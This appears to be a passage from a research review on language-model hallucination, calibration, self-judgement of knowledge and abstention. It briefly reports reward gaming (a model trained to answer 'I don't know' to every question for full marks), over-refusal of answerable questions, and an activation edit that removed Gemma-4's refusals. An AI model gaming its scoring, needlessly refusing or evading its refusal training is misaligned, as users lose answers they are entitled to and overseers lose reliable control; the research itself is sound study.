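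Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) tested Anthropic models with up to 52 billion parameters in an influential early study, *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*. The largest model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions with lettered options. When the researchers replaced one option with "none of the above", the model became less accurate and less well calibrated, and chose that option too rarely. The model could also judge its own answers to open questions. The answers it rated more likely true than false were correct much more often than its answers in general, and it judged short answers better when it first saw several of its other attempts.

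Kadavath and colleagues also trained models to predict, before answering, whether they would be right. For each trivia question, the researchers sampled 30 answers and used the share of correct ones as the target. On new trivia questions, the largest model's predictions had an AUROC of 0.864. Without further training, the AUROC was 0.93 for arithmetic but only 0.69 for programming and 0.61 for completing stories. Calibration on these new tasks was often poor.

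More recent models know far more, but they still often claim to know answers that they get wrong. Park and colleagues put trivia questions to three commercial models from late 2025. In a separate conversation, they asked each model whether it knew the answer, so that it could not base its judgement on an answer it had already given. They scored the results with

*d′* = Φ⁻¹(share of "yes" when right) − Φ⁻¹(share of "yes" when wrong),

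where Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a position on the normal curve. A score of 0 means that the model's "yes" contains no information about whether it will be right. They treat 1 as moderate and 2.5 as nearly perfect. The two middle columns here follow from the error rates they report:

| Model | Correct | "Yes" when right | "Yes" when wrong | *d′* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.2 | 85% | 95% | 77% | 0.94 |
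| Gemini 3 Flash | 93% | 97% | 88% | 0.68 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93% | 84% | 53% | 0.95 |

Gemini's judgement matched its actual result on 91% of questions, the highest figure of the three models. It scored this high because it claimed to know almost every answer and was usually right. It also claimed to know 88% of the answers it got wrong. The figures for wrong answers are less certain than the others, because two of the models made so few mistakes that some faulty questions could noticeably change their results.

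### Sampling several answers

A model that has not learned where Renn was born may name a different town each time it is asked. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) used this variation to measure uncertainty.

They have the model answer a question ten times, with some randomness in its choice of tokens. Another language model then groups the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other in the context of the question, so "Aarhus" and "He was born in Aarhus" count as one. The probabilities of the answers in each group add up to a probability *p* for that meaning. Semantic entropy is then

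SE = −Σ *p* ln *p*.

If the answers' probabilities are unavailable, *p* can be the share of answers that fall in the group. If four of the ten answers name Aarhus, three Odense, two Copenhagen and one Aalborg, the semantic entropy is −(0.4 ln 0.4 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1), or about 1.28. If all ten name Aarhus, it is zero. Without the grouping, ten phrasings of one answer would be counted as ten different answers.

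Across 30 combinations of models and question sets, semantic entropy distinguished right from wrong answers with an average AUROC of 0.790. Asking the model whether its answer was true scored 0.698, and a probe on the final hidden state scored 0.687. Semantic entropy needs no training examples, while the probe needs them and did worse on questions unlike them.

Farquhar and colleagues also tested GPT-4 on entities close to the moderately known ones in the mid-frequency hypothesis. They had it write about 21 people who have Wikipedia pages but no extensive biographies online, and split the text into 150 factual claims. For each claim, a model wrote questions that the claim would answer, and GPT-4 answered each question several times. The semantic entropy of these answers identified false claims better than asking GPT-4 directly.

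The method cannot catch a false answer that the model repeats every time, because ten identical answers have zero entropy whether they are right or wrong. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge this and say they designed the method for wrong answers that vary arbitrarily. They call these answers confabulations, which is not what the word means in neurology. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that all ten sampled answers were identical for about 12% of LLaMA3-8B's hallucinations on one set of questions. Repetition probably also explains why sampling is poor at detecting associated hallucinations, such as the claim that Obama was born in Chicago.

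The method can also separate answers that agree. A model asked when a television service launched sometimes gave the full date and sometimes only the year. The method put these in different groups and wrongly treated the answer as uncertain.

### Confidence about popular and obscure entities

If a familiar name makes a model confident, it should be most overconfident about entities whose names it recognises but whose facts it has not learned. Few studies divide entities finely enough to test this, but several compare popular and obscure ones.

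*I-CALM* (2026) tested GPT-5 mini and GPT-4o mini on questions about common and rare facts, and found both models better calibrated on the common ones. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) asked models to recommend products to Amazon users. For a Mistral model, 52% of recommendations matched the catalogue when users' target products were popular, and 28% when they were obscure. For a Claude model, the shares were 50% and 40%. The models' average confidence was nearly the same for both groups of users.

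In *One Score, Two Decisions* (2026), a study of rare diseases, a model with 32 billion parameters showed good discrimination despite poor calibration. Its ECE rose from 0.42 on less rare diseases to 0.73 on the rarest, but its stated confidence still ranked its answers about the rarest diseases well, with an AUROC of 0.905, much like the overconfident model in the last row of the first table. A model with seven billion parameters had an AUROC of only 0.571. The larger model's token probabilities had an AUROC of 0.36 on the rarest diseases, which means it tended to give wrong answers higher probabilities than right ones. These AUROCs are imprecise because the models rarely got such cases right.

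How accurately models judge their knowledge can also depend on how well known the answer is. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) grouped models' multiple-choice answers by the popularity of the chosen option. Average confidence stayed between 54% and 59%, but accuracy fell from 45% for obscure options to 3% for popular ones. When the right option was "none of the above", models chose it 11% of the time and the most popular name 34% of the time. The 3% is probably this low because the questions mostly used popular names as wrong options. Popular answers are unlikely to be wrong this often in ordinary use, but the models' confidence did not fall when a popular name was wrong.

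These studies suggest that overconfidence grows as entities become rarer. Because they compare popular entities with obscure ones, they could not reveal a peak in overconfidence among moderately known entities. To test for one, researchers would have to measure one model's confidence and accuracy on the same questions across the whole range of popularity.

### Learning facts without learning that it knows them

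Developers often update a model's knowledge by training it on new facts. If a model judged its knowledge by inspecting it, its judgements should keep up with these updates. Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models* that they usually don't. The paper borrows "feeling of knowing" from psychology to mean the probability of "yes" when a model is asked whether it can answer, without implying that the model feels anything.

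They first looked for where this judgement arises in the model. They corrupted the name in a question, restored the original hidden states one layer at a time, and measured how much each restoration recovered the original yes-or-no judgement. In Qwen2.5 models of six sizes, the strongest effect came about two thirds of the way through the layers. In the seven-billion-parameter model, it peaked at layer 20 or 21 of 28 for all six wordings they tried. Earlier research on factual recall had found the strongest effect about a third of the way through.

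Fu and colleagues take this as a sign that judging knowledge happens later than recalling a fact. But the late effect came mainly from the tokens after the question, where the model prepares its reply, so any yes-or-no question might produce a similar effect. The effect also appeared whether or not the model's judgement was correct, so it shows where the model forms a judgement but not whether that judgement is accurate.

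The training experiments are stronger evidence that the two are separate. The researchers trained seven models on factual answers, then trained them to judge whether they could answer. The AUROCs here show how well the yes-or-no judgement predicted a correct answer:

| Model | Accuracy before and after learning facts | AUROC at first | After learning facts | After also training the judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
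| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 20% → 22% | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.73 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 35% → 41% | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.78 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 39% → 51% | 0.74 | 0.52 | 0.79 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 53% → 60% | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.82 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 66% → 72% | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.83 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 68% → 72% | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74% → 76% | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.74 |

Learning facts made all seven models more accurate, but six became worse at judging what they knew. The decline was large only in the model with three billion parameters, and the two smallest models could hardly judge their knowledge to begin with. The more consistent finding is that the models' judgement did not improve as they learned more.

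Fu and colleagues distinguish *illusions*, where a model judges that it can answer but its answer is wrong, from *omissions*, where it judges that it cannot answer but its answer is right. After learning facts, the models changed in different ways. In the 7B model, illusions fell from 51% to 36% of wrong answers, but omissions rose from 20% to 39% of right answers. In the 32B model, illusions rose from 62% to 73% and omissions stayed at 8%.

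Training models to judge their own knowledge improved discrimination in all seven models, but it did not always reduce illusions. Over both rounds of training, the 14B model got better at ranking questions, and its AUROC rose from 0.76 to 0.83. But it answered "yes" far too readily, and its illusion rate rose from 50% to 79%.

### Training the judgement separately

Fu and colleagues then developed a method to keep a model's judgement of its knowledge up to date as it learns. They add two separate sets of weights, one for learning facts and one for learning to judge its own knowledge. To teach facts, they sample answers from the model, correct only the part that is wrong, and train on that part. They save several versions of the model during this process and train the judgement on all of them, so the right judgement about a question can change from "no" to "yes" as the model learns the answer.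 Finally, they reward the model for judging correctly and then either answering or explaining why it can't.

On 1,000 trivia questions that the 7B model had not trained on, the results were:

| Model | Accuracy | AUROC of the judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 67% | 0.69 |
| After ordinary training on facts | 55% | 0.52 |
| After the new method | 69% | 0.81 |

Illusions fell from 68% of wrong answers in the original model to 43% after the new method, while omissions rose from 12% of right answers to 18%. An existing method that also trains the judgement reached the same AUROC on the original model, but lowered accuracy to 62%. The new method therefore mainly keeps the judgement good after an update, rather than making it better than before.

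The judgement also needs retraining as knowledge changes. Its illusion rate rose from 46% to 75% when the researchers trained it once and then updated the facts twice more, but fell to 20% when they retrained it after each update. The approach also failed for two Llama 2 models, which learned new facts but whose AUROC stayed at 0.50 even after training on judgement.

Park and colleagues trained models differently, using an evolution strategy. They made many copies of a model, added small random changes to each copy's weights, and asked every copy factual questions and, separately, whether it knew the answers. A copy earned two points for a right answer with "yes", one point for a right or wrong answer with "no", and nothing for a wrong answer with "yes". They then moved the original weights towards those of the best copies and repeated the process. When they rewarded only accurate self-judgement,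 the model learned to reply "I don't know" to every factual question and "no" when asked whether it knew the answer, which earned full marks.

With the full scoring system, the range of *d′* across five open models rose from 0.04–0.64 to 0.89–1.02, similar to the scores of GPT 5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. AUROC reached about 0.75 in the three Qwen models. The gains carried over to three other sets of questions and to a prompt that invited the model to say "I don't know".

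To check whether the model was merely recognising familiar names, Park and colleagues taught a small Qwen model facts about fictional events, then used ordinary trivia to train it to judge its own knowledge. Its *d′* for the fictional facts rose from 0.20 to 0.65, and they conclude that familiarity cannot explain the improvement. However, they had taught the model only half of the fictional answers, so the questions about that half may simply have become more familiar than the rest. Their figures also imply that the trained model almost never answered "yes", since its judgements were right 48.97% of the time and always answering "no" would have scored 48.91%. The *d′* of 0.65 therefore rests on very few "yes" answers and is weak evidence of how well the model can judge new knowledge.

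### What sways the judgement

Fu and colleagues found that their trained model, like the students in Koriat's experiment, was sensitive to misleading clues. They selected 1,149 questions that the model had answered wrongly in all 16 attempts. Its average confidence that it could answer was 41% when its wrong answers were mostly different from one another, but 81% when at least 80% of them were the same. Its judgement is therefore least reliable when it repeats the same wrong answer. Semantic entropy also misses these mistakes, so combining the two methods may help less than one might hope.

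Words placed before a question had an even larger effect:

| Text before the question | Confidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 41% |
| Unrelated words | 18% | 42% |
| Related words | 67% | 48% |
| False but related sentences | 77% | 40% |

Unrelated words cut the model's confidence by more than two thirds without making its answers worse, while false sentences made it more confident and slightly less accurate. But Fu and colleagues did not run these tests on the untrained model, so the training may have caused this sensitivity.

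### Does a self-report reveal the model's own state?

A model can predict its mistakes fairly well without examining its own knowledge, because almost any model will find a question about an obscure medieval bishop harder than one about the capital of France. To address this problem, Kadavath and colleagues compared two models of similar ability trained on different text. Each was slightly better at predicting its own success than the other's, which suggests that the predictions depended partly on what each model knew.

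*Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026) reviews studies on both sides of the dispute over whether models can monitor their own processing. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026), one of the most sceptical papers, sets two conditions for introspection. The self-report must depend on something in the model's internal state that nobody could work out from the input alone. It must also come from a representation of that state, not just from a process the state triggers. A rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever a hidden state is unusually large could be very accurate, but it would not be introspection because the state only triggers the report.

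To meet the first condition, a model's self-report has to do better than a simple classifier that sees only the input. Singh and colleagues applied this test to a study in which models read false statements, for example that the capital of France is Rome. The original researchers had measured how strongly each model's hidden states favoured the true and false answers, and asked the model to predict these measurements. Singh and colleagues trained a classifier on only the initial vectors for two names, such as "France" and "Rome", before the model had processed them. The classifier matched or beat the models' own predictions. For example, it predicted the strength of the true answer correctly 57% of the time, compared with 48% for Gemma 3 27B.

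They suspect that the classifier detected how common each name is. If so, a model's report about its beliefs could seem insightful even if the model were responding only to how common a name is.

They also re-examined an Anthropic experiment in which Claude models sometimes noticed when a researcher had added a concept to their hidden states. Here the self-report does depend on the internal state. But Singh and colleagues added a comparison in which only the prompt changed, telling the model that it was obsessed with some topic. Two open models that had detected the real interventions often reported this as one too, and they could not reliably tell the two apart when offered both options. They may have detected only that something was unusual. (Singh and colleagues could not test the original Claude model.)

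They do not claim that models are incapable of introspection, and they describe a study that offers some evidence of it. Dillon Plunkett and colleagues trained GPT-4o to make choices using randomly chosen preferences, such as how much weight to give the size of a flat. The model never saw the preferences written down, but its later descriptions of them correlated with its actual choices at 0.54. Models without this training could not guess the preferences. This result meets the first condition, although the model may have been recalling a learned fact about itself rather than observing its own decisions.

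By this standard, an AUROC of 0.75 or 0.81 for self-judgement is evidence of introspection only if a classifier that sees only the questions does worse. The finding that models' judgements often fail to reflect new facts also fits the sceptical view, since the questions stay the same when the model's knowledge changes.

A judgement based only on how hard a question looks can still warn users that answers about obscure bishops may be wrong. It would be less useful for moderately known entities, because Renn's name may be equally familiar to two models when only one has learned where he was born, and nothing in the question shows which one.

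## Can these signals make a model abstain at the right times?

A model's stated confidence or a probe on its hidden states can indicate that an answer may be wrong. Someone still has to decide how strong that signal must be before the model abstains, which depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer.

### How sure should a model be?

Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, declining earns nothing, and a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points, where *t* is at least 0 and less than 1. If the model's answer has probability *p* of being correct, answering earns on average

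*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*).

This is positive only if *p* is greater than *t*, so a model should answer only when its confidence is above *t*. If *t* is 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points. A model with 60% confidence in its answer about where Tobias Renn, the imaginary potter, was born would average 0.6 − 0.4 × 3, or −0.6, by answering, so it should decline. With 80% confidence, it would average 0.2 and should answer. Koriat and Goldsmith's students faced the same kind of choice when they could skip questions.

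Plain accuracy scoring sets *t* to zero, so a wrong answer loses no points. Answering earns *p* on average, and declining earns zero. Any guess with a chance of being right therefore scores higher on average than "I don't know", even a birthday picked at random, which earns an average of 1/365 of a point.

The rule is only as reliable as the confidence estimate it uses. A model that is wrongly 90% sure of Renn's birthplace will answer whether the threshold is 75% or zero.

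### Do tests reward guessing?

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that initial training makes false answers likely and that tests then reward models for giving them. For example, they asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates. Three chatbots each invented a different title for his doctoral dissertation, though ChatGPT's version mentioned its actual topics, online algorithms and machine learning.

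The first part of the argument compares producing a correct statement with judging whether a statement is valid. Any model can serve as a judge if we count a statement as valid when the model gives it a high enough probability. Kalai and colleagues prove that

error rate ≥ 2 × misjudgement rate − |V|/|E| − δ.

The misjudgement rate is how often these judgements are wrong on an equal mix of valid statements and random errors. |V|/|E| is the number of valid statements divided by the number of possible errors, and δ measures a kind of miscalibration that initial training tends to keep small. Each person has one correct birthday and 364 wrong ones, so |V|/|E| is small too. A model that cannot tell right birthdays from wrong ones must therefore often state wrong ones.

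For facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, this implies that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a model fresh from initial training should hallucinate on at least about 20% of birthdays. This is because the number of facts that appear once indicates how many others never appear. Renn's birthplace, which one exhibition notice mentions, would be a fact that appears once.

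The second part concerns later training, which could teach the model to decline to answer. The team examined ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gave it partial credit, but possibly less than it gave a fair answer with some false details. Developers who use such scores to choose between models will favour models that guess.

The team tested this in a follow-up. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, gave four models the 4,326 short factual questions of a benchmark called SimpleQA. They then added a simple check, in which the model answers twice and declines if it judges the two answers inconsistent. The shares of wrong answers here follow from the scores they report:

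| Model | Correct | Wrong | Correct with check | Wrong with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% |

The check removed between a third and two thirds of the wrong answers, but it also lowered every model's accuracy, so it would look harmful on a leaderboard based on accuracy. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty for a wrong answer in the question itself, so that a model can guess when there is no penalty and abstain when there is one. With the penalties stated, the check improved the scores of all four models.

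Other papers extend the theory in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) or offer rival ones. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) extends the argument to the reward models that score answers during training. If these reward models favour long, confident answers, the language model learns to invent details. *Innovation* (2026) points out that an earlier version of the theory did not really define truth, since it counted as fact anything that the source of the training text might contain. Under that definition, a model trained on Wikipedia would hallucinate whenever it stated something that Wikipedia leaves out. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* allows any set of statements to count as errors, but assumes that the training text contains none of them.

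*AbstentionBench* (2025) suggests instead that models may fail to abstain because they are fundamentally unable to reason about uncertainty, in which case better scoring would not help much. The 2026 experiment supports both views to some extent. When the researchers told the models that they would lose one point for a mistake, GPT-5's average score rose from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22, even without the check. The models could evidently hold back when mistakes were penalized. But when they lost three or nine points for a mistake, all four scored below zero without the check, so they would have done better by declining every question.

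The argument that scoring gives models bad incentives is logically strong, but these experiments do not measure how much those incentives have shaped any model. The argument also does little to explain which questions a model gets wrong. Accuracy scoring rewards a guess about any name, so it cannot explain why Claude 3.5 Haiku declined to answer about Michael Batkin but invented a paper for Andrej Karpathy. Kalai and colleagues also note that models often invent references to publications, even though most publications appear repeatedly on authors' web pages, in journals and in talk announcements. The prediction about facts that appear only once does not explain these errors, which the researchers think may come from how poorly models store what they have read.

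### Risk and coverage

A model can avoid all errors by never answering, so the share of its answers that are wrong (*risk*) means little without the share of questions it answers (*coverage*). *When Should LLMs Abstain?* (2026) therefore does not count lower coverage as a failure unless the errors are also reported.

A risk-coverage curve shows how risk changes with coverage. Suppose a detector ranks five answers from most to least trustworthy, and in that order they are right, right, wrong, right and wrong. If the model gives only the first answer, coverage is 20% and risk is 0%. As it adds the other four one at a time, the risk becomes 0%, 33%, 25% and 40%. The average of the five risks, known as the area under the curve, is about 0.20. Lower is better. A perfect ranking of these answers would score 0.13, and a random one would score 0.40 on average.

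Brzezinka used this measure to compare his familiarity probe, which acts before the model answers, with four detectors that act afterwards. He tested them on 320 Polish names per model, a quarter of them invented. One detector was semantic entropy over five sampled answers. The other three read the hidden states of a generated answer, and he had to adapt two of them to his setting. The last column leaves out Gemma-4:

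| Method | Bielik-11B | Gemma-4-12B | Qwen3-14B | PLLuM-12B | Average | Without Gemma-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.697 | 0.381 | 0.944 | 0.811 | 0.708 | 0.817 |
| MIND | 0.785 | 0.353 | 0.967 | 0.841 | 0.737 | 0.864 |
| EigenTrack | 0.712 | 0.383 | 0.964 | 0.909 | 0.742 | 0.862 |
| D²HScore | 0.728 | 0.405 | 0.986 | 0.972 | 0.773 | 0.895 |
| Familiarity probe | 0.701 | 0.712 | 0.923 | 0.852 | 0.797 | 0.825 |
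| No detector | 0.841 | 0.600 | 0.978 | 0.922 | 0.835 | 0.914 |

On average, semantic entropy does best and the probe worst. Almost all of the gap comes from Gemma-4, the only model that refuses to answer. Its refusals were mostly about unfamiliar names, and the judge marked most of these refusals as correct answers. A detector that uses the text of the reply can identify a refusal and score higher by ranking it as safe, while the probe scores lower because it ranks unfamiliar names as risky.

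The same mistake made Gemma-4's error rate look like 60%. The rate was 90% among the questions it answered, and no method did much better than that once Brzezinka removed the refusals. Without Gemma-4, the probe trails semantic entropy by only 0.008 and beats the other three detectors, even though it doesn't need a generated answer.

None of these methods makes the models reliable on this test, because a detector can only withhold bad answers, not improve them. Qwen3-14B was mostly right about only 7 of the 320 names, so even a perfect ranking would score about 0.90.

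The comparison also suits the probe better than a test of moderately known people would, because a quarter of the names were invented and the probe separates these from real names better than any of the other methods. But Renn is real, so a high score for his name may be accurate even if his birthplace is missing from the model. We also can't compare the probe's output directly with *t*, because the probe estimates the chance that the entity exists. As an estimate of the chance of a correct answer, its output was off by 41 to 64 percentage points on average. Brzezinka could correct this by rescaling the scores, but error rates were so high that predicting the same chance of error for every name would have looked just as well calibrated.

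### Catching invented details as they appear

A probe can also monitor an answer while the model is writing it. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) had models write long answers about people, court cases, medicine and other topics. Claude 4 Sonnet then searched the web for each name, date and citation and labelled it as supported or not. The researchers trained a probe to predict these labels from each token's hidden state near the last layer. An entity's score is the highest score among its tokens, because often only one part is wrong, such as the last digits of a year.

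For Llama 3.3 70B, a simple probe had an AUROC of 0.87 on long answers, compared with 0.71 for semantic entropy. Training small additional weights alongside the probe raised its AUROC to 0.90. Asking models directly whether a sentence they had written contained a hallucination gave AUROCs of only 0.58 to 0.68 on long answers. The labels are imperfect. When the researchers planted 904 errors in accurate text, the labelling method found 81% of them and wrongly flagged 16% of the entities left unchanged.

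This design is more promising for someone like Renn than a familiarity score, because the probe uses the proposed birthplace as well as the name. It also works on text from other models, with AUROCs usually only 0.02 to 0.04 lower, which suggests that it detects more than the writing model's own uncertainty. It may be detecting whether the details fit together. Probes did worse on text from larger models, perhaps because a smaller model cannot check facts it never learned.

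Obeso and colleagues name false links between real entities as the core limitation of their approach. Their labels do mark a real place as wrong if it is wrong in its sentence, so Chicago as Obama's birthplace should count as an error. But their overall scores combine these errors with invented names.

They also used the probe to make models abstain on SimpleQA, by stopping an answer as soon as any token scored above 0.5. Llama 3.3 70B then attempted 19% of the questions instead of 76%, and its accuracy on those it attempted rose from 28% to 50%. Across all questions, wrong answers fell from 55% to 9% and correct ones from 21% to 10%. The probe blocked more than four fifths of the wrong answers, but also over half of the correct ones.

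Whether that is worth it depends on *t*. If the penalty for a mistake is one point, the model's average score rises from −0.34 to about zero. If the penalty is three points, the score rises from −1.43 to −0.19, so declining every question would still score higher. Obeso and colleagues consider the loss of correct answers too large for practical use.

### Training models to decline

Developers can train the model to say that it does not know, instead of adding a detector. Robertson and colleagues show how much a model's tendency to decline questions affects its hallucination rate. Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B each gave a description that fitted the entity 38.8% of the time, so they seem to know about equally many entities. But Llama hallucinated on 30% of the questions and Gemma on 59%, because Llama declined far more often.

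Models can also decline too much. *Know2Guess* (2026) measures how often models decline questions they should decline and how often they decline questions they should answer:

| Model | Declined when it should | Declined when it should have answered |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 100% | 36% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 24B | 94% | 4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 92% | 6% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 81% | 33% |

Qwen3-8B needlessly withholds answers to more than a third of the answerable questions, even though it looks perfect in the first column. The two middle models do only slightly worse in that column and avoid most of these needless refusals, which shows that caution need not be indiscriminate. Llama 3 8B is not cautious enough and declines only 11% of the questions it should.

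Even so, the best models in this comparison answered fewer than half of the answerable questions correctly. They rarely declined those questions, so many of their answers must have been wrong. They may be good at identifying questions that nobody could answer but poor at identifying answerable questions that they will get wrong.

Evidence on training is discouraging for cases where a model recognises a name but lacks the relevant facts. The refusal training that Cheang and colleagues tried did little to prevent mistakes that draw on real associations with a person, and Fu and colleagues found that a trained judgement goes out of date as the model learns. More encouragingly, though the evidence is anecdotal, some of Obeso and colleagues' models became more cautious after training meant only to make hallucinations easier to detect. When asked who refereed a match, one model still named the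 wrong person but added that it could not confirm the answer.

### Looking the answer up

When a signal suggests that a model may not know the answer, the system can search for it instead of declining. Brzezinka proposes, but has not tested, using his probe to send questions about unfamiliar names to a search tool before the model writes anything. Detectors that need a finished answer cannot work this early.

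A gate's false alarm does less harm if it triggers a search, which takes the user a little time, than if it makes the model decline to give a correct answer. Suppose a correct answer earns one point, a mistake loses three, and a search leads to the right answer 90% of the time. Searching then earns an average of 0.9 − 0.1 × 3, or 0.6 points, before any deduction for the delay. A model that is 80% sure earns only 0.2 by answering from memory, so it should search even though it is above the threshold for answering.

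This allows a much stricter cut-off on familiarity, which would help with people like Renn. A system could answer from memory only about very famous people and look up everyone else. With a loose cut-off, it would look up the non-existent Orla Quistgaard but answer questions about Renn from memory. Even with a strict cut-off, it would fail to look up obscure facts about famous people, such as which papers Karpathy did not write.

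A search can also fail, especially for someone who appears in only a few dozen exhibition notices. Kalai and colleagues point out that the model then again has an incentive to guess, because accuracy scoring still gives no credit for admitting that the search found no answer.

### Whose questions go unanswered?

A gate withholds more correct answers about some entities than others. Brzezinka warns that a gate based on familiarity will abstain more often about less documented entities. Suppose a model knows the birthplaces of 95% of film stars and 60% of potters. A gate based on familiarity alone, with a threshold of 75%, would let the model answer every birthplace question about film stars and none about potters, including the 60% it would have got right. A signal of whether the model knows the particular fact would let many of those correct answers through.

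The same would apply to people from countries and languages that appear rarely in the training text. Gemma-4 is especially cautious about people, which shows that training can add a further disparity. Robertson and colleagues suggest that when a model declines to answer, it should at least tell users where to find reliable information, which would make a needless refusal less harmful.

An abstention policy is also easy to remove from a model whose weights are public. The small change to Gemma-4's hidden states that ended its refusals required no retraining, and Brzezinka concludes that abstention policies are not robust to such manipulation.

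### How current models balance errors and refusals

Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleQA Verified*, cleaned up SimpleQA by removing duplicates and wrong labels, which left 1,000 questions. In September 2025, the best model was Gemini 2.5 Pro, with an F1 score of 55.6. F1 combines the share of all questions answered correctly with the share of attempts that are correct, and works out as

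F1 = 2 × correct answers / (questions + attempts).

The F1 score penalises wrong answers only mildly. Attempting one more question raises the score whenever the chance of being right is more than half the current F1, so a model with an F1 of 55.6% gains by guessing when it has a 28% chance of being right.

*AA-Omniscience* (2025) is a stricter test of knowledge in fields such as law, health and software. Its main score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so answering raises a model's expected score only when the answer is more than 50% likely to be right. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported that only four of 40 models scored above zero at the test's launch in November 2025, and that Gemini 3 Pro had the highest score, 13.

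Scores have risen a great deal since. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, released in October 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon leads with 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. The change of questions does not explain the rise, because the new version leaves out questions that had become too easy, and most models score lower on it than on the old one.

Two of these models reach their scores in very different ways. The percentages here follow from the published scores, accuracy and hallucination rates, and the last two columns apply different penalties to the same answers:

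| Model | Correct | Wrong | Declined or partly correct | Score if a mistake costs 1 | Score if a mistake costs 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 37% | 54 | 45 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 46 | 2 |

Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy on the leaderboard. But when it doesn't answer correctly, it gives a wrong answer instead of abstaining about two thirds of the time, compared with 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon. On these figures, Fable is the better choice only for someone whose threshold is below about 35%. It might abstain more often if told that each wrong answer loses three points, as the models in Kalai's experiment did to some extent.

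A year earlier, Anthropic's models had led the benchmark because they hallucinated little, while the scores of OpenAI's and xAI's models depended on accuracy, according to Artificial Analysis (2025). A developer's balance between errors and refusals can evidently change within a few model generations.

A low hallucination rate alone doesn't show that a model abstains at the right times. On an earlier version of the leaderboard, MiniCPM5-1B, a model with about one billion parameters, had the lowest rate, 1%. A model that small can't store many facts, so it must have declined to answer nearly every question it couldn't answer correctly, and probably many that it could.

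These benchmarks do not show whether models decline at the right times when they recognise a name but lack the fact. AA-Omniscience breaks its results down by field, not by how well known an entity is. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) tests recall with questions that interest many users and have answers in Wikipedia, so it leaves out most people like Renn. A model could therefore raise its net score by declining more questions about names it has never seen, without getting better at detecting gaps in what it has learned about names it recognises.

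## How closely do model errors match clinical confabulation?

Several researchers have borrowed the word "confabulation" from neurology for models' false answers, and a few have also borrowed clinical categories and theories. They disagree about what the word means when applied to a model, and two of the more careful definitions describe nearly opposite errors.

### The dispute over the word

In psychiatry, a hallucination is a sensory experience with no external cause. Smith, Greaves and Panch (2023) argue in *Hallucination or Confabulation?* that language models cannot hallucinate in this sense because they have no sensory experiences. They prefer "confabulation" because it refers to a mistaken reconstruction from existing knowledge, which the person does not recognise as mistaken. They admit that fewer people know the word, but think it has the advantage of not implying consciousness.

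The advantage of "confabulation" over "hallucination" is doubtful. The word avoids suggesting that models perceive things, but it suggests that they hold beliefs, because patients believe their confabulations and feel strongly that they are right. For example, *Large Language Models are Null-Shot Learners* (2024) compares provoked confabulation with how models respond when told to use a section of examples that is missing from the prompt. The paper suggests that models "may honestly believe" the section exists. A simpler explanation is that the instruction to use the section makes text that assumes it exists more probable.

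Smith and colleagues also note that confabulation often follows damage to the right side of the brain, which leaves the left side to produce fluent but unrealistic accounts. They liken a language model to that left side, and a human supervisor to the missing right side. Consistent with this, half of the 20 patients in the Granada trial, *Effectiveness of a neuropsychological treatment for confabulations after brain injury*, had had a stroke in the right middle cerebral artery. But the same damage on the left often causes severe language disorders, which may explain why so few patients with left-side damage appear in studies of false statements. Schnider links the orbitofrontal cortex, rather than one side of the brain, to the kind of confabulation that patients act on. The analogy also can't be used to predict which questions a model will get wrong.

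In *How Not to Talk about Chatbot Mistakes*, Pantsar and Fabry (2024) reject both "hallucination" and "confabulation". They argue that a metaphor helps only if its source is clear and resembles the thing it describes. Confabulation has no settled meaning, and if we narrow it to false memories, it concerns events in a person's own past, which chatbots don't have. People also confabulate partly to make sense of themselves and their lives, and nothing suggests that chatbots do this. Pantsar and Fabry ask what we would lose by giving up mental metaphors for these mistakes.

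Their argument is a good reason not to call a model's error about a birthplace a confabulation in the full clinical sense. It is a weaker objection to comparing the two functionally. Confabulating patients also make mistakes about fairy tales and historical events, so the failure is not always limited to memory of their own past. A patient and a model could both answer because a check on retrieval failed, even though only the patient has personal memories.

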